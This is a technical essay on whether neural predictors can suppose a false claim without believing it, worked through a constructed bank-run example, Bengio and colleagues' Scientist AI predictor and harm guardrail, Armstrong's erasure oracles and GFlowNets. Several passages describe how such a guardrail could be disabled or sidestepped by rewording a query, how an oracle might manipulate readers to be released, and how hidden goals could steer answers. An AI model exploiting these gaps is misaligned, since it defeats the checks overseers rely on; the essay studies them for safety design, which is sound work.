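# Whether learned neural world models can tell a counterfactual supposition from a believed falsehood

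## What separates supposing a claim from believing it

A world model is a learned system that predicts the present or future state of the world from partial information. The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea in 1943, when he proposed that organisms have "working models" of the physical world in their minds, which let them try out an action before taking it. Researchers now apply the term to video generators, the simulators inside game-playing agents and robot software that anticipates the effect of a movement, but they disagree about what these have in common. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), defines a world model as a system that compresses how the physical world changes from state to state, using a finite amount of computation. In a wider sense, the term also covers networks that answer verbal questions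 about banks and elections as well as falling objects.

Much of a world model's usefulness comes from answering questions about what is not the case. For example, an engineer might ask what the pressure would do if a valve stuck, while the valve is working. To answer, the model has to treat a false claim as true for the length of that question. A neural network might do this while keeping track of the fact that the valve works. Or training might have left it treating the valve as stuck already, in which case it could answer correctly without supposing anything.

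The problem is simplest to pose for a predictor, a network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, Q(y | x). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a proposal for safer AI on such a network, and its definitions are precise enough to use here. The paper starts with a prior P₀, which assigns probabilities to all the ways the world might be, and updates it on a dataset Dₙ of n observations. The result is the posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). The correct response to a query is Pₙ(y | x), the posterior probability of y once x is added to the data.

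Nobody can compute that number exactly for a sizeable model, because each question requires a new sum over every hypothesis. The usual solution is amortized inference, in which engineers train a network until a single pass through it returns roughly what the full sum would. Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens once and serves all later questions. The network's weights then produce each probability on demand, so there is no table of probabilities to read, and nothing forces the probabilities to be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues concede that their predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution.

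As a working definition, a network believes a claim H if it assigns H a probability near 1 when the context does not supply H, and also uses H in its other answers. It supposes H if it takes H as given for one question without changing the probability it assigns to H outside that question. A false believer is a network that gives the right answer "under H" only because it treats the false claim H as true everywhere. These definitions describe patterns of output and do not depend on whether a network has anything like a mind.

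### Supposing a claim as learned and as imposed

The philosophical source is a 1929 remark by Frank Ramsey about two people arguing over whether q will hold if p does. He wrote that they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. This idea is usually called the Ramsey test and formalized as conditional probability, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976), Lewis contrasted conditional probability with a second rule he called imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world where the claim fails to the most similar world where it holds. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), tied the contrast to grammatical mood. Indicative supposition means accepting a claim as a matter of fact and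 never requires revising anything already certain, whereas subjunctive supposition means considering how things would be if the claim held.

In Ernest Adams's standard example, someone who supposes that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy concludes that somebody else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot, but someone who supposes that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy concludes that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. The first supposition is indicative and the second is subjunctive. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) treats both as provisional belief revision. The supposer temporarily adopts the opinions they would have after learning the claim or, in the subjunctive case, after learning that a "local miracle" had just made it true.

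This account defines the answer under a supposition as the answer of somebody who has come to accept the claim, which is why supposing and believing are so hard to tell apart from a single answer. Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses a supposition function, which takes a probability function P and a claim A and returns a probability function P_A in which A has probability 1. A supposer computes P_A but still has P, while a false believer has only something very close to P_A. The two should therefore agree on any question that can be answered from P_A alone, and their agreement is not a sign of a fault in either.

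Supposing a claim imitates believing it, with one exception: a supposer does not take over the believer's claims about its own state. *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* raises the problem of sentences like "It's raining but I don't believe it". Nobody can sensibly believe the whole sentence, but it is easy to suppose, since it describes ordinary ignorance. The same exception applies to a network. If somebody supplies N as a hypothesis and asks what probability the network ordinarily assigns to N, the right answer is still the probability it assigns without the hypothesis.

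For networks the two moods become two operations on probabilities. Conditioning treats H as something learned. It keeps only the possibilities in which H holds and rescales them:

P(y | H) = P(y and H) / P(H), provided that P(H) is not 0.

Treating a claim H as evidence changes the probabilities of its causes as well as its effects. Intervention, written do(H), instead treats H as imposed from outside. A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To intervene, one deletes every arrow that leads into H, sets H to true and recalculates. This changes the probabilities of H's effects but not of its causes.

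Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, use one small model to compare supposing a claim as something observed with supposing it as the result of an intervention. Alice supposes that the fire alarm in her office goes off. The chance of a fire is 0.5%, the alarm detects 98% of fires, and without a fire it still goes off 15% of the time. If she supposes the alarm as something observed, her probability for a fire rises from 0.005 to 0.032, and her probability that the building is hot rises from 0.055 to 0.08. If she supposes it as the result of an intervention, neither probability changes. The alarm's effects have the same probabilities in both cases, 0.95 that her colleague Bob hears it and 0.98 that people evacuate the building.

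The effects agree in this model because a fire leads to an evacuation only through the alarm. Many real questions lack this structure. In *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, Schwarz asks what would have happened if the government hadn't bailed out the banks, and answers that some of them would almost certainly have gone bankrupt. He points out that the probability of bankruptcy under this supposition is not an ordinary conditional probability. Someone who learned today that there had never been a bailout would see the banks still standing and infer that they had been healthier than everyone assumed. The banks' health affects both the bailout and the bankruptcies, so the answer depends heavily on whether the supposition is allowed to change it.

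Under imaging, the supposer goes to the most similar world, but the rule does not specify which similarities count, so it cannot determine on its own what should change. Schwarz calls the analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". Gebharter and colleagues argue that the rule needs a proper account of causation to guide it. That seems right here, because a tester needs a definite number to check a network's answer against, and a causal model supplies one.

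Conditioning is also undefined for hypotheses already ruled out, because the ratio has no value when P(H) = 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an everyday example: if you take yourself to know that Ann is in Paris, you have no use for "if Ann is not in Paris", though you can still wonder what would have followed had she not been there. Robert Stalnaker made a related complaint in 1968, quoted in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*, that Ramsey's suggestion covers only people with no opinion about the antecedent. In the definitions of Bengio and colleagues, the posterior given x is guaranteed to have a value only where the prior gives positive probability to x together with the data. Their trained predictor nonetheless returns a number strictly between 0 and 1 for every query it accepts. So if H contradicts the data, a network will still produce an answer to "given H", but there is no conditional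 probability for that answer to approximate. An intervention can still have a definite answer, since it needs only the causes as they were and the mechanisms that lead from H to its effects.

### The bank example

The following example is constructed, and its numbers describe no real bank. It involves three claims.

- S: the bank is sound. P(S) = 0.5.
- N: nobody publishes a forecast about the bank. N has probability 0.08 if the bank is sound and 0.02 if it is not.
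- R: depositors run on the bank. R has probability 0.05 if S and N both hold, 0.30 if N holds but S does not, 0.20 if S holds but N does not, and 0.60 if neither holds.

Forecasters in this world nearly always publish, but they withhold forecasts slightly more often when the bank is sound, because there is less to warn about. A published forecast frightens depositors, so someone might want a predictor to estimate the chance of a run on the hypothesis that its own forecast is never published. The bank's soundness is a common cause of the forecast and the run, which the fire alarm example lacked.

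The four combinations of S and N have probabilities 0.04 (sound, no forecast), 0.01 (unsound, no forecast), 0.46 (sound, forecast) and 0.49 (unsound, forecast). Hence:

P(N) = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05

P(R) = 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.46 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.391

Suppose N as learned. The absence of a forecast is good news about the bank, so the probability of soundness goes up, and the risk of a run follows:

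P(S | N) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

P(R | N) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

Now suppose N as imposed: a court bans the forecast, say, without looking at the bank's books. The ban carries no news about soundness.

P(S | do(N)) = 0.5

P(R | do(N)) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175

Both calculations use the same two risks, 0.05 for a sound bank and 0.30 for an unsound one, but weight them differently. Removing the forecast lowers the risk from 0.391 to 0.175, and the further drop to 0.10 comes entirely from treating the forecasters' silence as evidence that the bank is sound. In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, Bradley identifies the probability of a subjunctive conditional with the credence one expects of an expert who reasons faultlessly and has all the information available at the time. An expert who has seen the books would put the risk at 0.05 or 0.30, and someone who hasn't seen them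 should consider these equally likely, so the expected credence is also 0.175.

Take two networks. The supposer has the probabilities just given. Training has left the false believer with a probability of 0.9999 for N, and with everything else arranged as it would be for somebody who had learned N at that strength. Its distribution is therefore a weighted average:

P′(·) = 0.9999 × P(· | N) + 0.0001 × P(· | not N)

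This is Jeffrey conditionalization, the standard rule for learning something with less than certainty. Gebharter and colleagues use it for indicative suppositions that stop short of full acceptance. If N is in the context, the supposer and the false believer both return 0.10 when asked about a run. The false believer would also return 0.10 without N.

Asking more questions of the same form does not help distinguish the two networks. Jeffrey's rule moves probability between the possibilities where N holds and those where it fails, but keeps the proportions within each group the same. The two networks therefore give identical answers to every question conditional on N, whatever else the context contains. They also give identical answers conditional on "not N", so a tester who checks that the network can handle both the hypothesis and its opposite will still pass this false believer.

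A customer then walks in and quotes the forecast. The probability of this is 0.001 if nobody has published a forecast, since somebody would have had to forge it, and 0.5 if a forecast exists. We then ask each network for the probability of N, the claim that no forecast exists, without supposing N in the query. The supposer starts with odds of 0.05 to 0.95 on N, and multiplying these by 0.001/0.5 gives a probability of about 0.0001. The false believer starts with odds of 9,999 to 1, which the same multiplication reduces to about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.952, so by its estimate the customer's forecast is most likely a forgery.

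When the query includes N, the two networks agree again. If no forecast exists, the quotation must come from somewhere else, so the supposer also dismisses it as a forgery. Both networks still give a run a probability of 0.10, assuming the quotation bears on a run only through what it indicates about N. The supposer is reasoning correctly under a hypothesis, though it may look deluded in a transcript. Its response to the quotation differs from the other network's only when the query doesn't assume N.

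| Query | Supposer | False believer |
|---|---|---|
| Run, given N as learned | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Run, given N as learned, after the quotation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| N, with N left out of the context | 0.05 | 0.9999 |
| Run, with N left out | 0.391 | 0.10 |
| Bank sound, with N left out | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Run, with N imposed | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| N, after the quotation, with N left out | 0.0001 | 0.952 |
| Run, after the quotation, with N left out | 0.406 | 0.115 |

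### Four marks of a supposition

The rows on which the two networks differ yield four marks by which to recognise a supposition.

1. H's own probability is unchanged once the question is over. The supposer gives N a probability of 0.05 before the question and 0.05 after it. The words "once the question is over" matter, because a query that contains N makes N certain for any coherent network, and asking about N inside it is a waste of a question.

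2. The actual facts stay available. With N left out, the supposer returns the real risk of a run, 0.391, where the false believer understates it by a factor of nearly four. This needs its own check, since the answers of an amortized network need not cohere. A network might return 0.05 when somebody asks it point-blank about N and go on computing the risk of a run as though N were true. Such a network fails the second half of the definition of supposing in practice, if not in letter: the false claim has leaked into questions that never mentioned it. Nor does it believe N in the full working sense. Real networks may well turn out to be mixtures of this sort, and a single question about H would miss them.

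3. H's causes move or stay according to the kind of supposition. The supposer raises the probability of soundness to 0.8 when it takes N as learned and leaves it at 0.5 when it takes N as imposed, and so it gives two different risks, 0.10 and 0.175. The false believer gives 0.10 both times. Its probability for soundness went up to 0.8 when it acquired the belief, and an intervention leaves the causes wherever they happen to be.

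4. Contrary evidence still counts once the query no longer contains H. After the quotation the supposer is all but certain that a forecast exists and puts the risk of a run at 0.406. The false believer goes from 0.10 to only 0.115.

A network that firmly believes a claim will give nearly the same answer under both kinds of supposition, whatever the particular numbers. If a coherent network gives H a probability p, its answers to "y", "y given H" and "y given do(H)" all lie within 1 − p of one another, because only the possibilities in which H is false can make them differ. For the false believer, that gap is at most 0.0001. If training had instilled N without changing the probability of soundness, the network would answer 0.175 to both questions, which is right for the ban and wrong for the news. In both cases, it gives effectively the same answer to two questions whose answers should differ.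 The argument assumes coherence, so it does not rule out a network that passes by memorising the correct response to queries marked do(N), without supposing anything.

The fourth mark varies in degree with how strong the evidence is. If a second customer independently quotes the forecast, the false believer's odds on N fall from 20 to 1 in favour to about 25 to 1 against, a probability below 0.04. If its credence had been exactly 1, no number of customers would have lowered it. A tester therefore has to pick evidence strong enough to overturn a doubtful claim but too weak to overturn a settled one. With too many quotations, the false believer's answer about the forecast resembles the supposer's.

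## The Scientist AI predictor, which is asked questions under a hypothesis

The predictor Q(y | x) is the core of Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without having any goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. The system would first be used as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action does harm, and the surrounding code would block the action if the estimate is too high.

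Even a system that only returns probabilities affects the world, because people act on them. If it forecasts a bank run, the forecast may lead depositors to withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case, in which several different forecasts would each come true if people saw them. A predictor designed only to be accurate could give any of these forecasts, and its answer would help determine what happens.

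The proposed remedy is for users to ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the predictor's output has no influence on reality, for instance because someone deletes it at once. The same paper mentions a stronger version, in which the predictor answers for a world where it does not exist. Both hypotheses are forms of self-exclusion, and both are normally false, since people ask for forecasts in order to read them. A network could therefore give the right answers under self-exclusion either by supposing that nobody reads its output or by believing that nobody does.

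### An oracle with occasional unread answers

The idea goes back to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. The paper assumes the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would manipulate its readers into releasing it if that earned a reward. In the proposed design, a mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

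Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and E the erasure. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Since answers that people read earn nothing, the best policy is to answer E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure.

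In its formal version, this oracle supposes that its answer goes unread but doesn't have to believe it. It can compute E(F | E) while assigning erasures their true, small probability, just as anyone can work out what they would do if they won a raffle. The abstract could suggest a false belief, because it describes the oracle as choosing its answer "as if it expected nobody to ever read it".

The predictor treats this supposition as something learned, because E(F | E) is an ordinary conditional expectation. If a lottery decides which answers to erase, the result is the same as for a counterfactual supposition, since an erasure is then no evidence about anything else. In the bank example, the two kinds of supposition gave 0.10 and 0.175 because the forecasters' silence was evidence. With a lottery, both would give 0.175. If the operators chose which answers to erase, the results could differ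 again.

The network that Armstrong and O'Rourke actually trained predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Company number i earns 26 − i if nobody sees the prediction. If the public sees it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network predicted, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, takes only the company's identity as input, and learns only from erased episodes, in which nobody sees the prediction. Its error in those episodes falls to zero, but its error on published predictions does not. Under the profit formula, a published prediction that equals the unread profit is too low by 30% of that profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the companies.

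This network's input has no place to specify whether people will read the prediction, so it returns 6 for the company's earnings in both cases. It therefore uses "nobody reads this" in all its answers, which is half of the working definition of belief, and no query can test the other half. This makes it closer to a false believer than to a supposer, although it gives exactly the answers its designers wanted.

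*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws Armstrong's design as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world, in which the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a slightly different design, in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to choose its answer. The operators don't have to throw answers away, but there are also no real episodes from which a network could learn what an unread answer leads to, so the system has to get that from a causal model.

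### Facts and records of what people said

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues build their predictor around such models. Its basic units are statement-variables, each named by a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The variable takes the value 1 if the sentence is true. "Hello!" can't name a variable because it is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" can. The context x and the statement y are combinations of these variables, and the training target is the posterior Pₙ.

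Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs appear in factual syntax, as plain claims about the world. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates the purpose with an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would start to output the sentence as fact. In a contextualized dataset, each repetition would be a true record that someone wrote the sentence.

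Whether the Earth is flat then becomes a latent variable, which the data never show directly, so the network has to infer its probability. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that could account for a record. If the record asserts a claim, the Explainer must include that claim. The network therefore has to assign a probability to the Earth being flat every time it explains why someone said so. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a better explanation would be a group of people with false beliefs, which also fits everything else known about the planet.

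If this works, it closes one route to false belief, in which a network takes over a claim because many people repeat it. It does not by itself separate supposing from believing, because a hypothesis in a query uses factual syntax as well. Written out in full, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The hypothesis x and the dataset Dₙ play nearly the same role in this formula. The ideal posterior conditions on both as evidence, and x counts as a supposition only because the next query drops it and keeps Dₙ. A trained network encodes Dₙ in its weights and receives x as input, so the two stay separate only as long as training doesn't also encode hypotheses in the weights.

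### Modelling the effect of an answer

For hypotheses about the predictor's own output, the 2026 design uses interventions. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the number Q computes from the answer the system releases, which may differ from it or be no answer at all. They require training to teach Q to respond correctly to queries of the form

Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

the probability of y if something set the released answer to q. Adding the do-term may change the probabilities of future variables only. "Past" here has a causal meaning: it covers the records in the dataset and anything that could have helped to cause them, while every released answer counts as future.

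If the dataset includes the bank's accounts, the bank's soundness belongs to the past, because it helped cause them. Its probability must then stay at 0.5 when someone supposes that the system withholds its forecast. The design thus makes the third mark of a supposition, that causes do not change under an intervention, a training requirement.

The guardrail gives a practical reason for this. It withholds answers it expects to do harm, so a log of its decisions would show withheld forecasts clustering around fragile banks. A network that later learned from the log and treated "the system withholds this forecast" as ordinary evidence would conclude that the bank was in trouble. In the bank example, treating the withholding as ordinary evidence led to the opposite mistake, because silence was taken as a sign that the bank was sound.

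The paper suggests two ways of teaching the notation. Engineers could show the predictor statements containing do-terms, generated from pieces of causal models. They could also set up toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome, and add the results to the dataset. A later section discusses the empirical question of whether networks learn the distinction this way. The theory is also unfinished, because do-terms are not strictly part of the formal language that the paper defines. The paper suggests treating an intervention as conditioning on an extra variable that encodes how the outcome would respond, but leaves the details for later.

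Where the 2025 proposal assumed the effect of an answer away, this design estimates it. A forecast suitable for release should satisfy a consistency condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

The forecast must still be the predictor's estimate after the predictor has allowed for people reading it. The fictional companies illustrate this condition, although the answers in that example are profits rather than probabilities. For the company that earns 6 when nobody reads the prediction, the consistent public prediction is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Both numbers are correct, 6 for an unread prediction and 10.5 for a public one.

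Sometimes several forecasts meet the condition, or none does. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 0.3, leaving the risk of a run at 0.2, but panic at anything higher, raising it to 0.6. Then 0.2 and 0.6 are both consistent. Now suppose instead that a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast reaches 0.3. If the risk is 0.05 with a rescue and 0.4 without one, no forecast is consistent.

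Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the scaffold, the code around the predictor, which has to follow explicit and audited criteria. It might pick the consistent forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits to the least about the future. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. In the regulator example, the closest forecast is just below 0.3. It is off by about 0.1 and happens to leave the bank without a rescue. The choice still has consequences, but people can inspect the code that makes it.

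In training, the predictor is asked questions that Fornasiere and colleagues paraphrase as "I know you may give a different answer, but what would be the probability" of the event if the predictor were to output q. Because the question is asked for many values of q, the network gains nothing by steering events towards a convenient one. However, the network must then suppose something about its own answer that is usually false. The overview calls evaluating these counterfactuals accurately an open problem.

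The guardrail depends on them too. It measures the harm from releasing an answer by comparing the log-odds of harm under do(answer = q) with the log-odds under do(no answer), and counts only an increase. (The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) If the harm is a run on the bank, imposing publication gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40, and imposing silence gives 0.175. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the forecast.

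A false belief in the network disables the guardrail only in some cases. The network in the bank example believes that no forecast ever appears, but do(answer = q) overrides that belief. Because it assigns a high probability to the bank being sound, it computes a risk of 0.28 with the forecast and 0.10 without it. The log-odds rise by about 1.3, and the guardrail still withholds the forecast. A network that believed its answers had no influence would compute the same risk in both cases, so the guardrail would never withhold anything. Believing "nobody reads this answer" therefore leaves the guardrail working and believing "this answer has no influence" disables it, even though the two seem interchangeable as hypotheses for avoiding self-fulfilling forecasts.

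### How far statelessness helps

In both papers, the predictor is stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query and it has no writable memory between queries. A hypothesis in one query therefore cannot carry over into another. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues added that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from details in the question. They suggest leaving the AI out of the query or, where that is impossible, again using self-exclusion by stating in the query that the AI has no connection to the outside world.

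A stateless predictor can still hold a false belief, because training can put one into its weights. The false believer in the bank example could be stateless and give N a probability of 0.9999 every time anyone asked.

Even within a single query, a supposition can carry over into steps where it doesn't apply, since one query may involve a long chain of reasoning. The Explainer samples sets of latent statements, Q evaluates them, and the system averages the results. Each step must keep or drop the hypothesis as the question requires. For example, a chain might first compute that the bank is sound with probability 0.8 given N, then reuse the 0.8 when estimating the actual risk of a run, without N. With no supposition about forecasts, a run has probability 0.188 if the bank is sound and 0.594 if it isn't. Reusing the 0.8 would alone be enough to change the answer to 0.8 × 0.188 + 0.2 × 0.594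 = 0.269 from the correct 0.391.

Training can also let a supposition affect Q's answers to questions that don't suppose it. The Explainer proposes latent statements, Q samples their truth values, and the resulting updates teach Q about things that the data never show directly. Some samples will treat a false claim H as true, and the updates computed from them change the same weights Q uses when H is not supposed. This would do no harm at the exact minimum of the training objective, because Bengio and colleagues require the posterior Pₙ to be the only minimum. But real training stops short of that minimum, and the theory doesn't establish how much the supposition might have affected Q's other answers by then.

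One construction in the paper splits the training objective into a part for explaining the data and a part for predicting future consequences, and it blocks the second part's training signal from passing back through the explanatory beliefs. This should help keep hypotheses about the future from changing the network's beliefs about the past. But if the same weights compute both the explanations and the predictions, training on the second part still changes those weights and could shift the beliefs about the past.

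The paper has a more direct result about confident errors. It defines a failure at level ρ as a query where Q is within ρ/2 of certainty while the posterior is more than ρ away from it. At ρ = 0.1, Q might be above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.9. The false believer's 0.9999 for N, against a posterior of 0.05, is such a failure. The paper proves that these failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the queries people actually ask, so the result follows almost directly. The paper also accepts that overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. The posterior can itself be wrong if the data are misleading, in which case a network that matched it perfectly would share the false belief.

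### Hypotheses that conflict with the data

If a hypothesis contradicts the data, the predictor has no conditional probability to approximate. Every answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, so a hidden goal could influence which one the predictor gives. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues treated this as a safety problem and asked that hypotheses be consistent with what the predictor has learned. Self-exclusion may or may not meet this condition, depending on how much of the AI it removes.

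The hypothesis "the system does not release this answer" is easy because intervening to make it true does not change the dataset. A released answer is a future variable, and the 2026 framework excludes causal models in which such answers influence data already collected. "The system never releases any answer" is similar, and the paper uses it as the baseline for measuring the total risk of a deployed system.

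The hypothesis "This AI never existed" is harder to handle. If the dataset contains a factual record of a program that the AI executed, the hypothesis contradicts that record. If the dataset contains only articles about the AI, contextualization keeps the hypothesis possible, because the data establish only that people wrote the articles. But a predictor that supposed the hypothesis as something learned would have to explain the articles some other way, perhaps as an elaborate hoax, just as the supposer in the bank example dismissed the customer's quotation as a forgery. The user did not want a forecast for a world full of fabricated articles. Supposing the hypothesis as imposed would mean removing the AI from history while deciding which records of it to keep, but the framework's do-queries cover only released answers.

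Even the easy hypothesis, that one answer goes unread, requires its writer to decide which other answers also go unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer has been erased. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Its operators would want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expectation given that both answers go unread, but would get E(F | E₁), which assumes only that the first does. The guardrail in the 2026 design has the same gap. It supposes that one answer is withheld but leaves the system's rule for all other queries unchanged, so a user could still get the forecast by rewording the question.

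### What a factual statement means to the network

All of this presumes that a sentence in factual syntax means what it appears to mean. The data rarely confirm such sentences directly outside science and mathematics, so Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will give facts about the world a central role in explaining what people say. They argue that one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many statements by different people, whereas a model without that fact has to explain each statement separately. Assumption 4.11 is that the network will not confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence. They reason that a sentence has to fit its paraphrases, translations, contradictions and any relevant measurements, and a distorted meaning would probably fail to fit at least one of these.

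The arguments are plausible, but the paper reports no experiments. Asked at a conference which part of the plan might turn out to be hard, Bengio (2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) said the meanings of latent statements might drift. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out completely, and he proposed evaluations that would compare the meanings with those of an ordinary language model. Fornasiere and colleagues say work on the system is under way, with empirical evaluation of each component at increasing scales.

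For Assumption 4.11, the 2026 paper proposes minimal-pair tests, which use two queries that differ in a single respect. One pair contrasts factual syntax with communication acts. In the bank example, if the context states as a fact that nobody publishes a forecast (N), the risk of a run is 0.10. If the context says only that a journalist reported N, and such reports are nine times as likely when N is true as when it is false, the probability of N is 0.32 and the risk is 0.31. A network that returns 0.10 for both queries is treating the report as fact, while one that returns 0.31 for both is treating a fact the user stipulated as only a report.

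The paper's other suggestions are paraphrase and translation tests, contradiction and entailment tests, and tests in domains where the training data consist mostly of communication acts. These check how the network interprets a sentence, but none compares an answer given H with an answer given do(H). A network could therefore pass them all and still fail to tell a learned hypothesis from an imposed one.

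### Whether learned probabilities can answer causal questions

Critics' more basic objection to the plan is that conditional probabilities learned from data describe which things go together, and no amount of data turns these associations into knowledge of causes. If they are right, the predictor has no sound basis for its answers to do-queries.

The bank example illustrates the objection with numbers. In the original model, the bank's soundness influences whether forecasters stay silent. A rival model could reverse the arrow, so that silence helps to make a bank sound, perhaps because it keeps lenders calm. With suitable numbers, the rival assigns exactly the same probability to every combination of soundness, silence and run, so no amount of watching banks could distinguish the two models. Yet under the ban, do(N), the probability of a run is 0.175 in the original and 0.10 in the rival.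 If the prior favours the original by 9 to 1, a million passive observations leave the odds at 9 to 1, and the predictor should answer 0.1675, the average of the two probabilities weighted by the prior odds.

Bengio and colleagues do not address the objection in this form, but their framework provides much of a reply. Their prior and posterior range over causal models, each of which assigns every variable its causes and a mechanism. The posterior therefore already includes probabilities for the effects of interventions, and the open question is what determines them. Timing is part of the answer, because the framework allows only models that respect the order of events. If the bank's soundness was settled before the forecasters fell silent, the rival model is excluded and the answer is 0.175.

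The rest has to come from data about imposed events. Outcomes that follow a court's ban can be recorded like any others, and if the court ignored the bank's condition when it imposed the ban, the ordinary conditional probability given the ban equals the interventional one. Data on twenty banks under such a ban, ten of which were sound, would favour the original model over the rival by about 87 to 1. The toy cases of performative prediction would provide the same kind of evidence about the predictor's own answers.

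The objection is right about passive data, but it doesn't show that a network trained on conditional probabilities can never answer a causal question. The paper requires its data to be informative, meaning that a growing dataset eventually yields everything that could be learned about the causal model from the observable variables. That may still not single out one model. The paper gives the example of two models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse holds, which no observation can distinguish. Where such ambiguity affects the answer, a do-query returns an average over the remaining causal models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. To compute it, the network must represent many causal models at once. Bengio and colleagues named GFlowNets in 2025 as one of the methods for this kind of inference.

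## GFlowNets over causal graphs: three places a hypothesis can enter

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds an object step by step, for example a causal diagram one arrow at a time. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until the network produces each finished object with probability proportional to a score that engineers choose. If a diagram's score is proportional to its posterior probability, the trained network samples from the posterior over causal diagrams. GFlowNets are also convenient for studying suppositions because the score, the data behind it and the network's inputs are separate, so one can put the same hypothesis into each and compare the results.

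### How a GFlowNet learns

Every partly built object is a state. Construction begins at a fixed state s₀, such as a diagram with no arrows. Each action turns one state into another, and an exit action ends the process with a finished object x. The sequence s₀, s₁, …, sₙ = x is a trajectory.

Engineers supply the reward R(x), a positive number for each finished object. The network supplies three things:

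- the forward policy P_F(s′ | s), the probability of moving from state s to state s′;
- the backward policy P_B(s | s′), the probability that a construction now at s′ arrived there from s;
- a single number Z, which should end up equal to the sum of all the rewards.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train the network to satisfy one equation on every trajectory:

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ) × … × P_B(s₀ | s₁)

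They compare the process to water running through pipes. The left side is the amount of water that leaves the source and takes this route to x. The right side is the amount that should arrive at x, multiplied by the fraction that came by this route. Summing both sides over all the routes that end in x shows why the equation gives the right samples. The backward probabilities sum to 1, since every construction of x came by some route, and this leaves Z × P(x) = R(x). The network therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z.

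The training loss for a trajectory is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that older objectives compared neighbouring states, so an error at the end of a long trajectory took many updates to affect the choices at its start. Trajectory balance adjusts all the choices at once. Whitammer and colleagues prove that a network with zero loss on every trajectory samples exactly in proportion to the reward.

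The equation usually has many solutions, because different sets of steps can lead to the same final frequencies. Unless the engineers fix the backward policy in advance, two networks can represent the same posterior but build their diagrams differently. Differences between their individual steps therefore may not reflect differences in what they believe.

### What goes into the reward and what goes into the input

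Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, used the method to sample graphs of this kind. The fit is natural, since a graph is a discrete object that breaks down into a collection of arrows, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a later thesis on the subject, puts it. Their network starts with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops, while a filter rules out any arrow that would close a loop. The reward for a graph G is

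R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G),

the prior probability of the graph times the probability of the data D if the graph is right. By Bayes' theorem this is proportional to the posterior, P(G | D).

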